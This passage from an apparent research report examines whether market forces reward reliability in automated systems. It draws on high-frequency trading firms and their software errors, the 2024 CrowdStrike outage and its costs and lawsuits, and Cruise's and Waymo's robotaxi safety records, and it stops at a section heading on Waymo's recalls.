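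Lower leverage would have protected a fund, but competition discouraged it. Khandani and Lo describe an arms race in which each manager gains by borrowing more while the others hold back. They also compare two gambles. One pays $75,000 or $25,000 with equal probability, for an average of $50,000. The other pays $100,000 with a probability of 98% and loses $1 million with a probability of 2%, for an average of $78,000. Suppose each firm takes the same gamble every year and a $1 million loss puts it out of business. About 82% of the firms that choose the second gamble will survive ten years, earning more each year than any firm that chose the first. An investor comparing ten-year records would usually pick a firm with the hidden risk. Markets do eventually remove such firms, but they can reward them for many years before that happens.

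### Revenue fell and firms merged

The second shakeout was slower. High-frequency trading firms use automated systems to trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. The research firm TABB Group estimated that their revenue from US shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to below $1 billion in 2017. Share prices had become less volatile, which left fewer price gaps to exploit, and firms now needed faster data links and better hardware to stay in business.

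Shrinking revenue eliminated more firms than spectacular failures did. Many firms merged or sold their businesses, as Knight, Getco and Virtu did. In 2017, the trading firm DRW bought RGM Advisors, and Quantlab bought the high-frequency business of Teza Technologies. Of the firms that lost their independence in these deals, only Knight is known to have had a software disaster, and its market-making business had recovered before it merged.

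### How much speed is worth

The best evidence on which firms did well comes from Sweden, where the financial regulator's records name the firm behind each trade. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, followed 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They timed how soon each firm sent an order after another trader had accepted one of its standing offers, and used the fastest thousandth of these reactions as the firm's speed. The quickest firm's time fell from about 62 millionths of a second in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

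A firm's rank turned out to matter more than its speed in absolute terms. After allowing for differences in trading style, the researchers estimated these daily revenues:

| Speed rank | Revenue per day (kronor) | In dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth or lower | 10,900 | $1,400 |
| Second to fifth | 26,300 | $3,400 |
| First | 51,000 | $6,500 |

The fastest firm earned nearly five times as much as the slow ones because it reached more of the profitable trades before anyone else. It did not clearly earn more on each krona it traded.

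Speed might only be a sign of a well-run firm. To check this, Baron and colleagues studied two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to its computers. Three firms moved up the speed ranking and four moved down, and revenue rose more at those that moved up. The sample is small, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

New entrants tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave. A firm's revenue relative to its competitors' in one month strongly predicted its position in the next, with a coefficient of 0.63 on a scale where 0 means no persistence and 1 perfect persistence. Total revenue rose slightly in Sweden over the five years, whereas it shrank in the United States.

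*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) examines both the winners and losers of races to trade or cancel first. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, but the paper uses 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which include attempts that arrived too late. The messages cover 43 trading days in 2015. Each of the 100 largest stocks had about one race a minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price step, but the paper estimates that the total at stake in the world's stock markets is around $5 billion a year.

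Checking an order before sending it takes time, and these results imply that a check that adds ten millionths of a second could lose a firm a typical race. A firm that adds the check when its competitors don't loses trades every day, while the error it guards against may not occur for years. The market access rule reduces this disadvantage in the US because competitors have to make such checks too.

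Neither study measures errors or outages, so neither can directly compare reliability with speed. The closest measure in the Swedish data is the size of the position a firm built up during the day, relative to its trading. Firms earned about 21,000 kronor less per day for each standard deviation increase in this measure. Tight control of positions seems to go with high revenue, although this may reflect trading skill more than careful software work. Virtu, one of the firms in the Swedish sample, told investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Such a record requires a firm to avoid frequent costly errors, but also to make many small bets rather than a few large ones.

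The evidence on scale is weaker. Baron and colleagues examined the public accounts of five large firms and found that technology, data and administration made up 15–30% of their costs. Most of the rest was fees and interest, which rise with trading. That suggests size brings modest savings. But a small firm must spread the cost of the same data links over much less revenue, and small private firms don't publish accounts that could show how much this matters.

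### HanMag and Citigroup

Size matters much more after an error. On 12 December 2013, HanMag Securities, a small South Korean broker, sent the Korea Exchange 36,100 mistaken orders for options on the country's main share index, according to the Financial Times. When the market opened, one option could be sold for 32.5 points and bought for 34.55. HanMag offered to sell it at 0.51 or buy it at 62.65, according to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*.

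HanMag lost 46.2 billion won in 143 seconds, more than twice its 20 billion won of equity. NYIF's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* attributes the loss to a malfunctioning algorithm, while The Korea Times (2015) attributes it to an employee. Both may be right, because a person could not type thousands of orders that quickly, but a program could send them after someone entered one wrong setting.

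HanMag's assets covered less than half of its loss, and it could not be made to pay the rest. The exchange's clearing house, which guarantees that both sides of a trade get paid, settled with the winners the next day. The Korea Times reports that the exchange covered the loss from its reserves. However, *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that the money came from a fund that all the clearing house's members pay into, and that the exchange paid nothing. NYIF likewise reports that large foreign banks and brokers had to absorb losses. These firms had not made the error, and they had not profited from it unless they were on the other side of the trades.

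Most of the firms that had gained at HanMag's expense returned the money. One fund, which Asia Business Daily names as Casia Capital of Singapore, kept its gain, which The Korea Times puts at 36 billion won. If the fund had returned the money, HanMag's loss would have been at most about 10 billion won, which its equity could have absorbed. HanMag's survival therefore depended on a competitor's willingness to give the money back. Its bankruptcy trustee sued the fund and lost after nine years in court. Bizhankook reports that HanMag ceased to exist after the bankruptcy proceedings ended in October 2025.

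Citigroup made a much bigger mistake on 2 May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to sell the shares in portions over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. Swedish shares briefly fell by as much as 8%.

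Citigroup lost about $48 million on the trades. In 2024, two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it a total of £61.6 million, or about $78 million. Citigroup made a profit of $14.8 billion in the year of the error.

| Firm | Trading loss | Loss as a share of equity | What happened to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HanMag, 2013 | about $45 million | 230% | Bankruptcy |
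| Knight, 2012 | $461 million | 31% | Rescue, then merger |
| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | $38 million | 0.05% | No lasting effect |
| Citigroup, 2022 | about $48 million | 0.02% | No lasting effect |

HanMag, Goldman and Citigroup lost similar amounts of money, and only HanMag failed. Four firms are an illustration more than a test, but among them survival tracked the size of the loss relative to equity, not the size or carelessness of the error. Controls still mattered because they helped determine how much of each error turned into a loss. Citigroup would have lost far more if the whole $444 billion had reached the market.

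Speed is therefore the best explanation for which high-frequency firms made money from year to year, and capital is the best explanation for which firms survived a serious error. Reliability affects survival mainly by keeping a firm's worst error smaller than its capital. This gives a small firm that trades its owners' money a strong reason to prevent large errors, while a large bank can afford a Citigroup-sized error every year. The fines give the bank another reason to be careful, but they are imposed by regulators, not the market.

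### What firms learned, and what rules made them do

Firms can also become more reliable by learning from others' failures, without any of them closing. In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) drew on 189 interviews that they and their colleagues conducted at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. The trading firms among these institutions generally tested strategies on past data, introduced them gradually and had a "kill switch", which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. They routinely used it when their losses became excessive.

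Min and Borch spent more time at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system develops its own trading strategies. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables the firm used to monitor its system in Chicago. The system kept trading normally. Staff tried a slower monitoring tool, judged it inadequate and pressed the kill switch, although the firm had lost no money. The connection came back about 12 hours later, and staff checked every order and reviewed how they had handled the incident.

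In 2018, the firm also hired a US law firm to simulate a market disaster and question its staff as a regulator would. The lawyers judged its protections extremely strong, but the firm still tightened some of its monitoring.

No rule seems to have required Tyler Capital to stop trading that day or to stage a mock investigation. Its owners' money was at stake, which is the kind of incentive that market discipline relies on. But Min and Borch believe the firm went further than most, and they suspect it let them use its name partly because it wanted to set a standard for the industry. The exercise with the lawyers was also a rehearsal for dealing with regulators, so even this voluntary step was partly motivated by the prospect of enforcement.

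The spread of kill switches is even harder to credit to the market. The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, require trading firms to have effective risk controls and to test their algorithms. Min and Borch point out that words such as "suitable" and "appropriate" leave firms much freedom to interpret the rules. But the detailed technical standards explicitly require a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel all its orders immediately. Most of the interviews took place after the rules took effect, so they can't show how many European firms would have installed one without the requirement.

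| Practice | Required by rule? | Evidence that firms went further |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reach the exchange | Yes, in the US since 2011 and the EU since 2018 | Little, and Knight and Goldman fell short of the rule |
| Kill switch | Yes, in the EU since 2018 | Tyler Capital used it after losing only its monitoring |
| Testing of algorithms | Yes, in the EU, in general terms | Tyler Capital's staged disaster |
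| Gradual introduction of new strategies | Partly | General practice among the firms interviewed |

South Korea also relied on rules. About five weeks after HanMag's error, the country's financial regulators announced a safety plan for derivatives trading, set out in the FSC's *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014). Algorithms then accounted for about 40% of trading in the options that ruined HanMag. From September 2014, the exchange could correct or reject derivatives orders priced too far from the last trade, with limits of 1% to 5%. Like the US rule on erroneous trades, this rule spares the careless firm part of its loss.

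A shut-off that protects one firm can harm others. During the flash crash of May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public price feed ran more than 20 seconds late for some stocks, while the private feeds it sold to traders were late by less than a hundredth of a second. Many trading systems compared the two, detected a mismatch and stopped, as designed. With fewer buyers left, prices fell further. Official investigators thought these pauses played only a minor part in the crash, but Min and Borch cite later research that found they were critical. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a loss reaches a set limit, can similarly set off one another. Something similar happened in October 2025, when in about a day cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money.

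In such cases, withdrawing is the reliable choice for the firm, but it hurts whoever still needs to trade. Market discipline won't correct this, because no customer or investor penalises a firm for avoiding a loss. Min and Borch suggest obliging market makers to stay in turbulent markets. At the time of their study, the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day.

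### The failures nobody hears about

All of this evidence has a bias that is hard to remove, because most high-frequency firms are private. A firm that loses $5 million to a software fault and recovers has no reason to disclose it, and if it closes quietly a year later, outsiders will probably blame competition. Knight's $7.5 million loss in 2011 became widely known only because the SEC investigated the much larger failure that followed. The known cases are therefore mostly large losses at regulated firms, and nobody can calculate how often the survivors erred compared with the firms that disappeared.

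Near misses are even harder for outsiders to see. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Citigroup had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion in April 2024, when it meant to send $280. Two employees missed the error, and a third caught it an hour and a half later. No money left the bank. Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, according to an internal document seen by the newspaper. These were payment errors, not trading errors, but they give an idea of how much can go wrong at a surviving firm without appearing in its published losses.

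*Preventing Crashes*, in the HKS Student Policy Review, proposes that the SEC learn from aviation. It describes how US airlines collect data from daily operations and look for hazards before they cause an accident, an approach the aviation regulator came to rely on after a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996. A trading firm would have little reason to publish such data alone, because its competitors would learn from its mistakes and its customers would see errors that other firms keep to themselves.

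## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024: losses that fell on customers

Trading firms are a favourable case for market discipline because they pay for most of their own errors, while security software is a harder case. On 19 July 2024, the US company CrowdStrike sent an automatic update to Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers and blocks attacks without human approval. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and shops closed. Nearly all of the damage fell on CrowdStrike's customers and the people they served, so the outage is a test of whether a vendor suffers when others bear the loss.

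### Twenty values and a twenty-first field

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error stops the whole machine and not just one program. CrowdStrike changes Falcon in two ways. New versions of the program go through long testing, including certification by Microsoft. Between versions, the company sends out small files of detection rules so that Falcon can recognise new kinds of attack quickly. It regarded these files as configuration data, not code, and one of them caused the outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives the sequence:

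1. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon introduced a new type of rule. The definition of that type listed 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. Tests missed the mismatch because the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. Four rules released in March and April had the same wildcard and worked normally.
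3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic validator assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values and approved it.
4. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, reached memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later. The company had not run the new rules in the part of Falcon that interprets them before releasing them. According to its first review, it relied instead on the testing done in March, the validator and the earlier successful releases.

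CrowdStrike also sent the file to customers without a staged release, in which a vendor updates a few machines and watches for problems before updating more. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, staging leaves the machines updated last exposed to new attacks for longer, and security vendors, like high-frequency traders, compete partly on speed.

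The missing precautions were inexpensive, as they were at Knight, so CrowdStrike may have skipped them more because it was unaware of the risk than because it expected customers to bear the losses. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because a firm that bears little of the loss also has less reason to look for such risks.

### How the costs divided

Parametrix, which models technology outages for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024). The average loss ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Healthcare companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10–20% of the losses, because large companies agree to pay the first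 part of any loss themselves and their policies have low limits.

| Who bore the cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fortune 500 companies, uninsured | $4.3–4.9 billion |
| Their insurers | $0.5–1.1 billion |
| CrowdStrike's expenses after insurance, to July 2026 | $0.18 billion |

Parametrix published its estimate within a week, using a model rather than companies' accounts. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, most foreign ones and the public. Its total for airlines was $860 million, but Delta Air Lines alone claims a net loss of about $500 million: $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel, as the Australian radio station 2LT reported.

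Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and recovered more slowly than other airlines. Its chief executive said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice (Fortune, 2024). CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that Delta's outdated computer systems and refusal of help had prolonged the disruption, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual accounts, reports that the outage and related matters cost the company $60.1 million after insurance in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million the following year. Its *Current Report* (2026) shows a net cost of only $3.6 million in the next six months. The total of $181 million is about 11 days of the company's current revenue. It consists of items such as legal fees, repairs and testing, so little of it compensated anyone. CrowdStrike describes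 its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and expects its insurers to cover them in full.

Most of the compensation came as "customer commitment packages", which offered discounts, extra products, professional services, flexible payment terms or longer subscriptions. The packages reduced CrowdStrike's later sales, so the company bore some of its customers' losses.

### Why the vendor owes so little

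Business software contracts usually exclude the vendor's liability for indirect losses, such as a customer's lost profits, and cap it for everything else, often at the fees the customer paid over a year. Courts generally enforce these terms between companies, though many make exceptions for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. AI vendors' contracts contain similar terms.

Suppose a customer pays a vendor $3 million a year and an outage costs the customer $500 million. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the customer recovers at most $3 million, or 0.6% of the loss. The vendor would owe the same $3 million if the outage cost $50 million, so it has no legal reason to care about the difference. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, except that the limit comes from the contract rather than the firm's assets. CrowdStrike had $5.4 billion in cash in October 2026, enough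 to pay Delta's whole claim ten times.

Liability caps have a reasonable economic defence. The average airline lost 24 times as much as the average manufacturer, and a vendor liable for all losses would have to charge airlines far more or make manufacturers subsidise them. Customers also know best what an hour of downtime costs them, and they can keep spare systems. If Delta could recover every dollar from CrowdStrike, it would have less reason to modernise its own technology.

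This defence is weaker for the CrowdStrike outage than for most software failures. Customers had little control over when the rule files arrived, while CrowdStrike could have prevented the crash with a few lines of code. The company does offer some customers a limited warranty that pays certain costs if the product fails to keep hackers out, but the crash did not involve hackers.

### The lawsuits so far

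Delta sued in October 2024. One of its claims was that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, which could defeat the cap. In May 2025, a Georgia judge dismissed Delta's fraud claims but let it try to prove gross negligence. She noted Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The ruling doesn't show that Delta will win, because Georgia judges can dismiss a claim at this stage only if they are certain it cannot succeed, as Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains. CrowdStrike's lawyer told The Register's Jones that any award would be in the "single-digit millions", less than 2% of Delta's claim.

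| Lawsuit | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Delta against CrowdStrike | Both sides gathering evidence in mid-2026 |
| Airline passengers against CrowdStrike | Dismissed; appeal court agreed in May 2026 |
| Airline passengers against Delta | Some claims going ahead, January 2026 |
| Shareholders against CrowdStrike | Dismissed in January 2026, now final |
| Shareholders against its managers, on the company's behalf | Dismissed in March and April 2026 |

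The passengers are third parties to the sale of Falcon, and they have won nothing from CrowdStrike in court. Their remaining claims are against Delta, which they accuse of wrongly refusing full refunds. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports that a judge has let them revive some of the claims the court had dismissed. If they win, Delta will have to pay them, and the cap may stop it from recovering the money from CrowdStrike.

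Some customers may have recovered more of their losses out of court. United Airlines' cyber insurer refuses to pay for the airline's losses because it says third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. This is only the insurer's side of the dispute, and it has an interest in making that argument. In mid-2026, CrowdStrike still faced requests for information from the US Department of Justice and the SEC about the outage and how it had recorded certain sales.

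### Customers stayed but bought less for a while

In the first full quarter after the outage, CrowdStrike's gross retention, the share of existing subscription revenue it kept, was over 97%. It had fallen by less than half a percentage point, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Half a percent of the company's subscriptions was then worth slightly more than $20 million a year.

The outage hurt CrowdStrike's new sales. The table shows the annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions) that CrowdStrike added in the same quarter of each year, so seasonal differences don't affect the comparison.

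| Three months to October | Recurring revenue added | Growth in the total over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $223 million | 35% |
| 2024 | $153 million | 27% |
| 2025 | $265 million | 23% |
| 2026 | $419 million | 27% |

CrowdStrike added $70 million less recurring revenue in the quarter after the outage than a year earlier. Morningstar, an investment research firm, noted that sales to large companies took 15% longer, probably because boards examined them more closely. Annual growth in recurring revenue fell to a low of 20% in July 2025, though it had been slowing before the outage, as growth usually does when a company gets bigger.

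If CrowdStrike lost that $70 million of yearly revenue for five years, it would lose $350 million. Adding the $181 million in expenses brings the total to $531 million, about a tenth of the Fortune 500's estimated loss. CrowdStrike's true loss is probably somewhat higher, because sales were also weak in the following months, but it would have to lose much more business for its costs to approach those of its customers.

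Rivals gained less than investors had expected. Shares in SentinelOne, a smaller competitor, rose about 8% on the day of the outage. But Morningstar found that managers at other security companies agreed with CrowdStrike that few of its customers were leaving. By November 2026, CrowdStrike was worth about $235 billion and had agreed to buy the security company Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

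### A $30 billion fall that reversed

CrowdStrike's shares fell 36%, from about $343 at the close on the day before the outage to about $218 two weeks later, while the US market fell by less than 4%. Shareholders lost roughly $30 billion, more than 160 times what the outage has cost the company in expenses. By late November 2024 the shares were back above their pre-outage price.

An event study would therefore find a very large reputational loss over a two-week window but might find none over four months. Investors seem to have priced in lawsuits and customer departures that mostly did not happen. Managers may still have learned from the fall in the share price that such failures can hurt them, since much of their pay is in shares and they could not know the price would recover.

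The later rise in CrowdStrike's share price is weak evidence that the outage was forgiven. In the three months to April 2026, the company bought back shares at an average of $366, only 7% above the price before the outage. Most of today's gain came afterwards, when Anthropic's Mythos model made company boards worry about AI-assisted attacks. SiliconANGLE attributes much of CrowdStrike's record growth in the summer of 2026 to that worry. A surge in demand for security software can hide a lasting penalty, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the outage.

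### Trapped or satisfied?

Customers may have stayed because of switching costs, which are what a customer loses by changing supplier, apart from the price of the new product. A company that replaces Falcon has to install another program on every machine, retrain its staff and perhaps accept weaker protection during the change. Subscriptions generally last one to three years, and by July 2026 about half of CrowdStrike's subscribers used six or more of its products. An analyst on the company's November 2024 results call said each additional product seemed to make leaving harder, according to Alacra Store's *Q3 2025 CrowdStrike Holdings Inc Earnings Call*.

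CrowdStrike compensated its customers partly with commitment packages of extra products and longer subscriptions, which also made it harder for them to leave.

But customers could also have stayed because they thought a repeat was unlikely. Switching would not recover the money they lost in July 2024, so only future failures mattered to the decision. Suppose a company would lose $44 million in another outage, the Fortune 500 average, and puts the yearly chance of one at 1% with CrowdStrike and 0.5% with a rival. Switching would save it an average of $220,000 a year, so if the change costs $2 million, it would take about nine years to pay off. The rival might not be safer, since other security products also run in the kernel and the outage had given CrowdStrike a strong reason to check its own.

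The evidence suggests that contracts were only part of the reason customers stayed. If contracts had been the only reason, more customers should have left as they expired, but retention rose in the quarter to July 2026. Extended subscriptions delayed some customers' decisions about whether to leave, and CrowdStrike warned investors in mid-2026 that more customers could leave. New customers are better evidence because they had no Falcon installation to replace. They brought in record new revenue that quarter, although many may have been responding to the scare over AI.

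Both explanations weaken market discipline. Klein and Leffler's model depends on customers leaving a firm that has let them down, but a customer who compares only future costs will often stay. A vendor that expects this knows it can survive one very costly failure if it repairs the fault convincingly.

### Safer releases, after the fact

CrowdStrike repaired this fault quickly. It had a fix for its internal tools on the day of the outage and put it into use eight days later. By 6 August it had begun releasing rule files in stages, pausing between stages to check for crashes, and had given customers more control over when and where the files arrive. It also began testing every new rule and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. The company declared the original fault "incapable of recurring", a promise that does not rule out crashes caused by other faults in future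 updates.

No court or regulator had ordered any of this. Delta had already hired lawyers and threatened to sue, but it did not do so until October. The speed suggests that CrowdStrike acted mainly to keep its customers and calm its investors, and partly because of the threat of lawsuits. Customers could have used the new control before the outage, but neither their bargaining power nor competition between vendors had produced it.

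Microsoft acted more slowly and affected more companies. It had its own reputation to protect, since the public had watched Windows machines fail. In 2025 it announced a way for security programs to run outside the kernel, where a similar fault would be less likely to crash the whole computer, and began offering it to selected vendors for testing. It also required the security companies in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Like the SEC's market access rule, this requirement puts careful companies at less of a disadvantage to their competitors.

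## Cruise and Waymo: robotaxi safety and commercial survival

The contrast between Cruise and Waymo appears to be the strongest case of a market rewarding the more reliable agent. In 2023, Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors (GM), and Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Cruise's cars crashed far more often. Knight and CrowdStrike kept most of their customers after a disastrous failure, but Cruise did not survive one. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, while Waymo now operates in 15 US cities.

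### The crash and what regulators heard about it

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and drove away. The Cruise car hit her too. According to Cruise, its software mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, and the car began to pull over, a safety routine that makes sense after a minor side collision, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. This greatly worsened her injuries.

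Cruise met regulators the next day. It said it had tried to send them a 45-second video that included the dragging, but connection problems cut the video short (Electrek, 2024). Those problems can't explain why nobody from Cruise told the regulators about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that GM and Cruise hired to investigate, found no intent to deceive and blamed the omission on technical difficulties, bad decisions and misplaced priorities, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

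California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless cars in other states too, although the order covered only California.

Cruise paid little by comparison. Fortune (2024) reported that the company faced a fine of up to $1.5 million from the state's utilities commission, which also licenses robotaxis, and offered to pay $75,000.

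| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| California's utilities commission | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, for a false report to NHTSA | $500,000 |
| The pedestrian, according to press reports | $8–12 million |

Cruise's operating loss in 2023 was about $2.7 billion, or $7.4 million a day. The fines and the settlement totaled less than two days of losses.

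### Crash, concealment or cost?

GM (2024) attributed its decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis to the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It had spent nearly $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. GM's explanation is plausible, because Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any scandal.

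But cost alone doesn't explain the timing. GM had known for years that robotaxis were expensive, and for more than a year after the crash its executives kept promising that Cruise would return, as Mathews (2024) noted in Fortune. By December 2024, though, Cruise had earned almost nothing for 14 months while Waymo expanded, so GM would have had to spend billions more just to catch up.

The crash alone might have led to a shorter interruption. Another driver caused the initial collision, and the DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks afterwards. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended the permits soon after. Concealing the dragging therefore probably made the suspension harsher and Cruise's return slower, though we can't know what the DMV would have done if Cruise had described it on the first day.

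All three causes probably contributed. Cruise lost its permits because of the crash and the concealment, then fell behind its competitors during the suspension, and GM probably left because of the expense of catching up. If robotaxis had been cheap to run, Cruise might have survived the crash.

Cruise was also less reliable than Waymo before October 2023. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared the two companies' crashes in San Francisco. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles, slightly below the human benchmark. Cruise had 58.6 under its testing permit and 63.9 under its commercial permit, both well above the benchmark. The samples were small, with roughly 14 crashes in about one million miles for Waymo and roughly 45 in about three quarters of a million for Cruise.

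GM still kept paying for the expansion. Regulators did not clearly distinguish between the two companies either. In August 2023, the utilities commission allowed both to charge for driverless rides around the clock. But about a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) calculated in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. It served 14 cities that month, according to Compton's (2026) *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and 15 by mid-November. In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion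 at a valuation of $126 billion.

It is hard to say how much of this is a reward for reliability. Waymo had lost its main US competitor, and Alphabet was willing to fund it for longer than GM was willing to fund Cruise. Riders may also choose a driverless car for privacy or novelty. Growth also doesn't mean that the business pays for itself. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard. Safety helped most clearly by letting Waymo keep its permits, without which it could not have grown.

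### Three comparisons with human drivers

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is strong, though Waymo produced much of it. Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, its researchers calculate a human crash rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the same areas. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They raise the human injury crash rate because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, then multiply it by Waymo's mileage.

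*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compares crash rates from 2021 to 2024. It uses federal crash reports and counts only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo's driverless cars. Smart Cities Dive reported Waymo's rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

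Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a third approach, which counts the liability claims that other people make after a crash. The benchmark for human drivers comes from claims by zip code. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Study | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
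|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%. Claims are the measure closest to this report's question because they cover harm to third parties that the company or its insurer may have to pay for. But the percentages are based on only nine property claims and two injury claims. The study also isn't fully independent, because three of the six people who wrote Swiss Re's first Waymo study also wrote Waymo's own crash papers.

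Waymo's measured safety advantage depends a good deal on the benchmark. Its injury-crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. These rates are 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, mainly because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. IIHS counted all crashes serious enough to report and found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a rate 4% higher than humans' in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

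Empty cars make the injury figures look slightly better than they should, since there is nobody inside to hurt. Waymo notes that airbags inflate whether or not a car is occupied, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. Even if the true reduction were half as large as Waymo's estimate, its cars would still be safer than human drivers on city streets.

### Why deaths are so hard to compare

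None of these studies tests whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, because deaths are too rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce 3.6 deaths. A fleet twice as safe would produce 1.8, and either fleet could easily have two by chance. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or worse over the same distance, while Waymo had about three, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

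The mileage needed depends on how large the true difference is, a point Waymo already made in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The table assumes that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and that the national rate applies:

| True reduction in deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 0.5 billion |
| 50% | about 1.9 billion |
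| 20% | about 13 billion |

The three quarters of a million miles that Chen and Shladover studied were too few for markets to judge Cruise's safety by deaths. If its cars had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have caused 0.1 deaths on average over that distance, so there was a 90% chance of none. Without a death, riders, investors and insurers could have learned of the danger only from minor crashes, which are common enough to count but are an imperfect guide to deaths.

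### Waymo's recalls

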